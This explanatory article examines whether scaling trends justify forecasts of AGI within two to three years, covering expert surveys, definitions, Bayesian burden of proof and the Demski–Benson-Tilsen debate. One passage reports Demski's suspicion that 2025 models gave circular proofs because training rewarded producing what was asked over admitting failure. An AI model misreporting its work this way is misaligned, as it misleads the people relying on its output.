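# Short-timeline forecasts of AGI and the burden of proof: whether scaling trends justify predictions within two to three years

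## AGI forecasts and what it means to bear the burden of proof

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasters have long disagreed about when, or whether, anyone will build it. Their predicted dates have moved much earlier since 2020. By late 2026, some heads of the leading AI laboratories expected AGI within two or three years, while the typical expert on one large panel still expected it around the middle of the century.

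Short-timeline forecasts rest largely on a record of steady improvement. Companies have put more and more computing power, data and research effort into much the same methods, a process researchers call scaling, and their systems have improved on nearly every measure. Critics accept most of that record but reply that a rising trend does not show that current methods already contain every idea AGI needs. They say that anyone who assigns a high probability to an early date must give an argument on that point.

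### How developers train a language model

Most short-timeline forecasts concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities.

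Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text through the model. At each point, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. A model that gets good at this one task ends up with broad abilities, because text such as the next line of a proof is hard to predict without some representation of how the proof works. Prediction error falls in a regular way as the model, the data and the computing power grow. Researchers call the formulas they fit to this decline scaling laws.

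A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on human feedback. Usually, people write sample answers for the model to imitate and then compare pairs of the model's own answers. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

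Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the kinds of output that led to success more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution first, so the model can find approaches that appear in no human example. The method works best where checking is easy and reliable, which is not the case for much cognitive work.

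Scaling therefore now means more than longer pretraining. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing power when the model answers, and the software that lets a model work as an agent over many steps. Todd argued in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and reports that they have so far.

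### What counts as AGI

Forecasters use the term AGI for quite different achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it is "most". A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities that psychologists measure. They score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Other definitions focus on one ability, such as automating nearly all AI research.

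Other definitions of AGI are based on economic effects. METR, a group that tests AI systems, cites one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10%. These effects can come long after the ability that causes them. Sarma and colleagues point to American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms first adopted it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

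A survey of people who publish at the main AI conferences provides the best evidence of how much the wording matters. AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

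That gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time firms need to adopt a technology, but the question was only whether such machines could be built. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, with researchers directing and checking the text, and errors like this are a reason to check the original wording.) *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd's review of expert forecasts for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, where people will want a human whatever machines can do, or they may not have thought very hard about the question. Either way, the survey's dates are less reliable than they look, and Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move the answer by another ten to 15 years.

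### A forecast is a spread of probability

A date such as "2030" summarizes, or should summarize, a set of probabilities for all the years in which AGI might arrive, plus some probability that it never does. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and less in each later year. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive that year. The running total first passes 50% in 2030, which is therefore the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Technology forecasts often have this lopsided shape because an invention can come decades later than expected but only a little sooner.

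This distinction matters for the best-known short forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people during 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates, most recently in November 2026.

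Survey medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one, and that both steps require judgement.

Some forecasts give a date but no probability. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, guesses that "we expect" meant about 50%. Its own estimate is about 6%. It proposes counting the prediction as clearly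 failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do such things as run AI research with virtually no human help.

### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

The newest large survey of experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting political and economic events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers the institute collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, pools the estimates of about 1,900 people on its main AGI question.

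Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shortened his earlier AGI forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, according to *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has long given about even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

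| Who, and when | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, October 2023 | AI that does every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
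| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | A system that meets four conditions, one of them general robotic ability | Median November 2030; middle half of the probability from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thinks that 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). By the same calculation, the chance by 2039, the experts' lower quartile, is about 20%, and AGI becomes more likely than not in the later 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. The panelists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

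The researchers' forecast of 2047 is the oldest number in the table. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only about a year, according to AI Impacts. Over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved from 2060 to 2047. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published on a later survey round from 2024, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

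Metaculus's forecast has moved further. In 2020 its median was about 50 years away, and during 2026 it moved from February 2033 to November 2030. 80,000 Hours considers the question's definition of AGI both too strict, because it requires a system to handle physical objects, and too loose, because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight. Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" system, with a median of September 2027, so largely the same forecasters give dates about three years apart for two definitions of AGI.

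80,000 Hours gives some weight to the forecasts of laboratory leaders because they see unreleased systems before anyone else does. It also discounts those forecasts, because the leaders have money to raise and few people reach such a job without believing in the technology.

Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than those of most groups. Todd compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054, but by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September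 2026. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the level they had predicted for the end of the year.

This gives the faster forecasts some support, but only a limited amount. Eighteen months is a short period, and several of the measures rose together for the same reasons, so they do not count as separate successes. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

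### Whether the trend continues, and whether it is enough

Todd's scorecard is mostly evidence about whether measured trends will continue, not about whether they would lead to AGI if they did.

If someone learning Japanese has memorised twenty words a day for three months, that record is good evidence about whether the pace will last. It is much weaker evidence about whether knowing 10,000 words will enable them to follow a conversation. Their grammar and listening might improve along with their vocabulary, as happens for many learners, or might need a kind of practice that flashcards don't provide.

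The two questions can have different answers. Someone may accept every projected benchmark score for 2029 and still doubt that a system with those scores could do most people's jobs. Others might think current methods are sufficient for AGI but expect money, chips or electricity to run short before those methods produce it. A short-timeline forecast requires favourable answers to both questions within two or three years.

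Some measurements do help show whether existing methods are sufficient. If those methods produce a result that people had thought would need a new kind of method, that is stronger evidence of what they can do than a further rise on a familiar test. Todd, for example, had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and had put the chance of AI solving a problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027 at only 7%.

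### What a burden of proof is

In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and how strong that side's evidence must be for it to win. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the claimant need only show that a claim is more likely true than false. The criminal standard is higher because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

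The consequences of being wrong matter for AGI too, but they affect what people should do, not what they should believe. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say will not. A sensible passenger treats the risk as serious without deciding that the 30% are right. Similarly, a government that sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2029 might prepare for it, but its preparations would not be evidence that the chance is higher.

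By convention, whoever asserts something should support it when challenged. This works well when one person makes a claim and the other merely withholds agreement, but it is harder to apply to the dispute over AGI timelines, where both sides can make claims. "AGI will probably arrive by 2029" is an assertion, and so is "current methods lack an essential idea". A critic who says only that nobody has shown current methods to be complete has asserted very little. If the critic also calls AGI by 2029 very unlikely, both sides have a claim to defend.

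Probability offers no neutral place to stand, because a figure of 2% is as much a claim as a figure of 60%. There the burden of proof becomes a pair of questions about numbers. What prior is fair, meaning what probability should a person give the claim before counting the evidence in hand? And how far should the evidence move it? Bayes' theorem connects them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

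The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If someone initially gives AGI within three years a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The same evidence raises a second person's estimate from 2% to about 7.5%. To reach even odds, the first person needs a likelihood ratio of 9 and the second needs 49. Two people can therefore agree on every observation, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether the case for a short timeline has met its burden of proof.

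People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose current methods lack some necessary idea or ability that nobody has yet identified. If this would limit progress only later, benchmark scores would rise for now much as they would if nothing were missing. Several more years of rising scores would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they would be little evidence about whether current methods are sufficient for AGI. If the gap would instead show early, as an ability that stayed flat while the rest improved, then broad progress with no such exception is substantial evidence that nothing essential is missing.

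## The case that current trends are enough

The best-known arguments for a short timeline combine the record of rapid progress with a claim about which abilities AI still needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Kokotajlo and colleagues used much the same reasoning for the scenario in *AI 2027*. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from 2025, examines the case more closely. In it, AI safety researcher Abram Demski defends a short timeline against objections from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked in the same field.

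Put together, the case has four premises:

1. The inputs to AI progress, chiefly computing power and better algorithms, will keep growing fast for several more years.
2. AI systems will keep becoming more capable as those inputs grow.
3. No known obstacle will stop them at or below human level.
4. They do not have to become good at everything. Once they are good at AI research, they will speed up work on whatever is still missing.

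If all four premises hold, AGI could arrive within a few years even though present systems lack some human abilities. Records of computing power and test scores give the first two a good deal of support, but the other two depend much more on judgment.

### Growing inputs and rising scores

Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind leading models roughly tripled each year, growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Better algorithms, which get the same results from less computation, contributed about as much again. Together, these give tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or a factor of 10,000 over four years. Aschenbrenner projected a larger increase, about 100,000-fold, for the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps,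 for instance by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work as an agent.

Public data through mid-2025 broadly matched his yearly rates, although the largest training runs were somewhat smaller than he had projected. Companies have to plan data centres years ahead, so outsiders can predict part of the next few years' growth. Demski and Todd both expect this growth to become much harder to sustain around 2030.

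Aschenbrenner relies on test results for the link between inputs and ability. One of his examples is MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When its creators released it in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems, and they wrote that progress would probably require new algorithms and not just larger models. Professional forecasters expected slow improvement. The best model solved 50% by mid-2022 and more than 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner concludes that "you should never bet against deep learning", the family of methods behind these models.

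Cases like MATH are good evidence that experts often see barriers where there are none, but weaker evidence that no barrier exists, because they cover only abilities that someone thought to name and found a way to test.

### School levels and the human ceiling

Demski opens the dialogue by comparing successive models with stages of schooling. Aschenbrenner had made the same kind of comparison a year earlier, with different labels.

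| Model | Demski | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | Elementary school | Not rated |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Middle school | Preschool |
| GPT-3 (2020) | High school | Elementary school |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undergraduate, in all subjects at once | Smart high-school student |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Graduate student, in all subjects at once | Not rated |

In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the models advanced by about eight years of schooling on Demski's scale and about 13 on Aschenbrenner's, going by typical ages. Demski seems to have had writing ability mainly in mind for the early models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, extending the line gives different answers depending on whose labels are used. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the rating of GPT-4 as a bright high-school student a leap of faith. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison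 is flawed, and Demski notes that GPT-4 did very well on a college-entrance mathematics test while making elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

Demski still thought the comparison was meaningful. He argued that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, it would soon surpass the best people in every field, and that it would be "an odd coincidence" for progress to stop right around human level. Human ability is one point on a long scale, and nothing about computing power makes that point special.

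Benson-Tilsen replied that the training data does make it special, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. A program that learns chess by predicting the moves of average club players will play more like an average club player as its predictions improve, blunders included. A model that learns to predict human text could likewise improve quickly through the range of human ability and then level off within it, and there would be no coincidence to explain. Demski conceded that this point invalidates his argument, "at least as written".

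### Training methods that raise the ceiling

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows that a system can surpass the human examples it learned from. It trained first on human games and then on games against itself, and it soon played better than any person. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second part of his essay, Aschenbrenner uses AlphaGo to argue that AI progress will not stop at human level. But AlphaGo could learn from a reliable score because the rules of Go determine who has won, and most cognitive work has no such score.

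Demski's repaired argument is that developers have already raised the ceiling for language models twice. With pretraining alone, the ceiling is at best whatever people can produce in large quantities. Training on human feedback raises it to whatever people can recognise as better, which may be much higher. For example, many readers can tell which of two short stories is better without being able to write either. In practice the gain is smaller, because the people who compare answers often work quickly, and the separate model trained to predict their choices learns their judgment only in part.

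Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the ceiling further, because an automatic checker can confirm a correct answer that no person has found. Each improved model can solve harder problems, and developers can train the next one on its solutions. Demski expects some of this skill to carry over to tasks that no computer can check. He observes that models trained this way do better on many tasks. The repaired argument depends heavily on how far this improvement extends, but he does not measure it.

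Demski's evidence also includes the dates of the two changes. Training with human feedback reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained on checkable tasks, in September 2024. He had wondered whether the leading companies were too committed to their existing methods to change course when the gains shrank, but the reasoning models persuaded him that they were not.

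Two changes give only a rough estimate of the rate. If such changes arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 78%, and of at least two about 44%. Further innovation would then be likely, but the next one might not supply what AGI needs, because a company can make a large and profitable advance without fixing the flaw that matters most.

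### Everything that follows from what people know

Demski uses two ideas to describe how capable language models might become. The first is the deductive closure of human knowledge, which is everything that follows logically from some combination of things people already know. He takes the phrase from an audience member at a live debate with Benson-Tilsen. Nobody has read everything, so many of these conclusions remain undrawn. Suppose one mathematician has proved that every object of type A is also of type B, and another, in a different field, has proved that every B has a certain property. Then every A has the property, even if nobody has noticed. A language model trained on both fields can combine their results step by step in its written reasoning. Demski thinks a system that reached the deductive closure would answer expert questions better than any human expert.

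The deductive closure, though, is too high a ceiling to provide much guidance. It includes every theorem that mathematicians could ever prove from their present axioms, even those that might take centuries to find. The important question is how much of it a system can reach. If a proof has 30 steps and each step has ten plausible moves, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences. No system can try them all, so it needs good judgment about which moves to make. Demski granted that the models of 2025 could not reach this ceiling.

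The inductive closure adds whatever a system could infer by generalising from known cases, drawing deductions from those generalisations, generalising again from the results, and so on. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that language models can do some of this. The researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unidentified function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. For example, a model trained on pairs in which 2 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 16 might write that the function multiplies by three and adds one, although no training example stated the rule.

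Benson-Tilsen thinks the experiment shows only that a model can attach a name to ideas it already has, such as multiplication and addition. He thinks the important ability is forming the ideas in the first place, as children do when they work out what a chair is before connecting it with the word. Demski worries that critics who reason this way will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do. The experiment supports Demski's modest claim that models can infer unstated rules. It gives much weaker support for an inductive closure that keeps expanding, partly because generalisations can be false and every later step would build on the mistakes.

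Demski's own experience with the models also made him doubtful. They explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any error that he could find, but made basic mistakes when applying it in slightly new ways. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, the proofs usually assumed what they were supposed to establish. He suspected that this was because training had rewarded models for producing what people asked for and not for reporting failure. Those failures occurred in models from 2025 or earlier. According to Todd, AI solved an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in September 2026, which is better evidence that AI can become highly capable than anything Demski could cite at the time.

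### Fixing one flaw at a time

Another member of the debate audience, Mateusz, compared the discussion to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen would name a shortcoming of language models, Demski would suggest how researchers might fix it, and Benson-Tilsen could then name another. After enough rounds, Mateusz argued, Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Pessimists about AI safety make the same point when they argue that safety needs a systematic solution because patching known dangers one by one leaves the unknown ones in place. By the same reasoning, a person who expects very powerful AI soon would need a systematic understanding of intelligence rather than a list of patches.

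Demski replied that failure has different consequences in safety research and capabilities research. The first unnoticed flaw in the safety of a superintelligent system could be fatal. When an attempt to make AI more capable fails, researchers lose time and money and then try again, so they do not need a complete theory in advance if they can fix each flaw when it turns up.

This is a good answer to the demand for a complete theory, but it does not support any particular date. Suppose researchers need six months on average to find and fix a flaw, and must work on one flaw at a time. Six flaws would take three years and 20 would take ten. Researchers can retry as often as they like in both cases, but only the smaller number fits a short timeline, and nobody knows the real number.

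Language models may also have one large flaw that nobody can fix without ideas from outside deep learning. One candidate is that they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. Demski once took this as a sign of a fundamental limit, but he changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language that a person learns from. Entrants matched GPT-2 by adjusting the models' design and going over the data more times. Benson-Tilsen responded that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets, and that his earlier view would have ruled out even GPT-2's level on so little data. The competition is therefore evidence against this specific barrier. Demski also suggested that a larger effort could reach GPT-4's level on the same amount of data, but this is a guess.

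His second reply to Mateusz was that many of the flaws may not matter, because AI could keep several basic weaknesses and still become good enough at research to do much of the work of fixing them.

### Why AI research might be enough

Aschenbrenner's case centres on the claim that "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". AI researchers work entirely on computers, reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results, so AI could do their jobs without robots or laboratories. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest advances were simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI agents working alone can now do many research tasks that would take a person only a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments.

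If AI could do all of an AI researcher's job, companies could run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated that they might soon have the equivalent of 100 million researchers, enough to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He acknowledged that the copies would still have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments, and that the last tenth of the job might be especially hard to automate, which he guessed would delay things by a couple of years. He also relayed an objection from his friend James Bradbury that universities already have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers who contribute rather little to progress at the leading companies, so it is not obvious that adding more would speed things up dramatically.

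*AI 2027* shows where the evidence for this part of the case ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending measured trends. They are substantially less certain about 2027, when AI-assisted research starts to change those trends. In the scenario, automated researchers help a fictional company discover two methods in March 2027. One lets a model reason and remember without writing its thoughts as text, and the other trains a model more efficiently on the results of its own most careful work. The company then has an AI that codes better than any human, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI.

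So the scenario assumes that present methods are incomplete and that AI will help find the missing ones within months. No trend in computing power or test scores can establish that AI will do this. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario similarly objected that skilled engineers can already turn a well-specified idea into code within hours, so the real shortage is of good ideas, which language models had so far been bad at producing. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggests in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, which leaves about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

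Alexander is more confident that limited computing power would not hold AI researchers back. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that better algorithms account for about half of all AI scaling since 2020. But researchers found those algorithms while their computing power was growing enormously, so we can't tell from this record how quickly they would have found them otherwise.

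Demski's version of the argument depends less on AI being original. He thinks AI research has long had too few people to carry out its ideas. A professor may have a plan for a system that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could test every neglected idea in the literature and combine the ones that work, even if the AI contributed no ideas. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI will speed up some of the relevant research but doubts it will more than roughly double the pace, because the ideas he considers necessary do not come ten times as often to people with ten times as much free time.

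The two versions need different evidence. Faster coding and better searching could be enough if people have already published the necessary ideas, but if the ideas are still missing, AI has to help create them. Demski concedes near the end of the dialogue that, on some definitions of creativity, there will be no wave of AI-assisted innovation if current AI has no creativity. His case therefore needs some evidence that current AI is at least a little creative.

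### From the argument to a probability

During the dialogue, Demski gives probabilities of 50% and 60% that by about 2030 there will be AI that can do almost anything better than people. That is a higher bar than AGI, and Benson-Tilsen repeatedly asks how the arguments lead to such high numbers. Demski answers with an analogy in which two people are watching water rise behind a dam. The water has risen exponentially for a long time, from an inch deep to several feet. One of them says that an overflow in the next five years would be too much of a coincidence. The other thinks the water is already quite high and the dam does not look very tall.

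Benson-Tilsen extends the analogy with a second dam further upstream. Somebody recently opened it all the way, which explains the sudden rise, but it can't be opened any further. The water behind it stands for humanity's accumulated writing, which AI companies have already used. Demski replies that this water is still arriving and may burst another dam when AI begins to collect and apply insights scattered through the research literature.

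The analogy helps explain why someone might take the trend seriously, but it can't be used to work out the height of the dam. Someone who finds every premise likely may still give the forecast less than even odds. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, and AGI would still have to arrive within the stated period.

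Demski lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 to about 30% after going through the next few years step by step. Major changes in training had come about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI assistants started to make researchers much more productive. For an explosion before 2030, either those changes would have to produce assistants capable of major innovation, or scaling alone would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. He was not sure that either was plausible. Earlier in the dialogue he had said that he would go no higher than 10% if training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else changed. Most of the 30% therefore comes from methods he expects people or AI to discover, rather than from growth in computing power.

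## The case that short forecasts must rule out missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the dialogue, sees no good reason to expect the new methods that Demski relies on to arrive within a few years. He had already set out his view in July 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, and in a later review of that essay he wrote that he still basically believed all of it.

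Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which hopes to use genetic engineering to produce smarter people who could work out how to make AI safe, as the podcast *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) describes. That plan would take decades to produce results, so it makes little sense if AGI is close. 80,000 Hours discounts the forecasts of laboratory leaders because of their interests. It might be fair to discount his forecast for the same reason, though by less, but he may have chosen the project because of his forecast.

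He also defines AGI more strictly than many forecasters do. He means a system that can work out how to work things out, as humanity has done, and can use the results to change the world on a large scale. In a comment below the dialogue, he wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised to see self-driving cars working soon, or AI taking over some jobs in customer relations. His argument is therefore weaker against forecasts of AI that does most office work.

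### The unstated premise

Benson-Tilsen thinks the usual case for a short timeline runs roughly as follows. AI systems can do many tasks they couldn't do a few years ago, and the list keeps growing. They may still be bad at truly novel tasks, but the list is growing, so researchers will soon build systems that succeed at those too. He calls this an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise, and says people mostly fail to supply the premise when he asks for it.

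He suggests three premises that people might have in mind:

- The tasks AI can do have been getting steadily more novel and creative, and this trend will continue.
- AI does not need to be creative, because it will help human researchers enough for them to invent creative AI within a few years.
- Current AI is already creative.

Demski relies on both the growing novelty of AI's work and AI's use as an assistant, and each would need its own evidence. The first requires evidence that novelty, and not just difficulty, has been rising, and the second requires evidence of how much faster AI makes the relevant research.

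Benson-Tilsen distrusts the growing list of tasks because people who build benchmarks need tasks that are short, easy to score and similar to one another, and developers train on tasks of the same kind. He thinks the best signs of general intelligence appear in work that takes a long time, has no clear score and leaves few examples to learn from. If so, the record of progress comes from a biased sample. Demski answers that people can test more than Benson-Tilsen allows. His own conversations about category theory, in which the models failed on slightly new questions, were such a test, and somebody could turn them into a benchmark.

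### The five steps

Benson-Tilsen's own argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computer hardware does not contain those ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. Before anyone looks at the evidence of progress, then, AGI is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
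4. Forecasters should therefore consider themselves fairly uninformed about the date, with some tilt towards earlier years.
5. An uninformed forecast spreads its probability over a long period, so it cannot put most of it on the next few years.

He means ideas on the scale of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error), probability distributions, or search. He thinks such ideas come from a few original thinkers, and that many have to come in order because each builds on the last. If so, hiring more people would do little to speed up progress. He claims, "though not super strongly", that some of these ideas are still missing.

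A familiar objection to the first step appeals to the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that make good use of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a task. Some people conclude that computing power matters and clever algorithms do not. Benson-Tilsen accepts Sutton's observation but points out that somebody still has to invent the general methods. Demski also accepts that AGI needs some new ideas, but he expects them to be much easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does.

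### What evolution had that AI training lacks

Benson-Tilsen expects that several ideas are missing, partly because of how evolution produced the human mind. When a mutation slightly changes how a brain develops, its effects build up over the animal's life. Natural selection acts on the total result, whether the mutation affects mental operations that last half a second, five minutes or five years.

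AI training gives most of its feedback on single attempts at a task, which are short and simple compared with a life. Developers also test new methods in small training runs and can afford few large ones, so they mostly notice problems that appear at small scale. Benson-Tilsen expects this to produce lopsided systems that are excellent where feedback comes quickly and weak where a mind needs years to show its quality. He compares AI researchers to lazy orchardists who pick the low-hanging fruit, and he thinks current systems are lopsided in this way.

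Demski agrees with all of this, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Quick feedback also makes research fast, and Benson-Tilsen himself expects people to build AGI about a million times faster than evolution produced general intelligence. Evolution also found every necessary idea without understanding any of them, so there is some limit to how hard they can be to find.

One part of the contrast has weakened since 2025, because AI has moved well beyond short tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years. This prediction covers only work that is easy to check and needs little novel thinking, so it leaves open whether AI can do tasks that are hard to score or require new ideas.

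The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that with enough computing power, people could find AGI by running an artificial evolution, without having the missing ideas themselves. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but doesn't think this will be possible soon. He expects the first attempts to produce basically nothing, because designing a simulated world where intelligence can evolve is itself a hard conceptual problem. Shortcuts that save computing power might also remove variation the search needs, and evolution takes a great many generations, which have to run one after another.

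### Whether "a long way off" follows

Demski agrees that hardware doesn't contain the ideas by default, but denies that AGI must therefore be a long way off. The same reasoning would seem to show that a bridge is a long way off, even in a country full of engineers trying to build one. Once people are working towards something, we can infer little about when they will finish from the fact that it won't assemble itself.

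A reader defended Benson-Tilsen by pointing out that for most of the time before bridges existed, they were in fact a long way off. Demski replied that this depends on what a person counts as known at the start. Someone who knew only physics would consider almost everything in the modern world very unlikely, from intelligent life to computers, and would need to learn about all of it before saying anything sensible about AI. Demski also worried that the line between starting assumptions and evidence is easy to move, so a critic could build a long wait into the assumptions and then exclude the reasons for expecting a short one.

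Benson-Tilsen then clarified that he meant an intelligent person with a stack of beams still has to understand loads and materials before building anything that stands, not that steel fails to assemble itself. Demski found this more reasonable. He compared his own short-timeline scenario to an architect who throws so many beams into a river that the heap rises above the water and people can drive across it, with no guarantee of safety. Benson-Tilsen said the heap would collapse under the first truck. He thought AI researchers were more like people who want to build a bridge without even an intuitive understanding of gravity.

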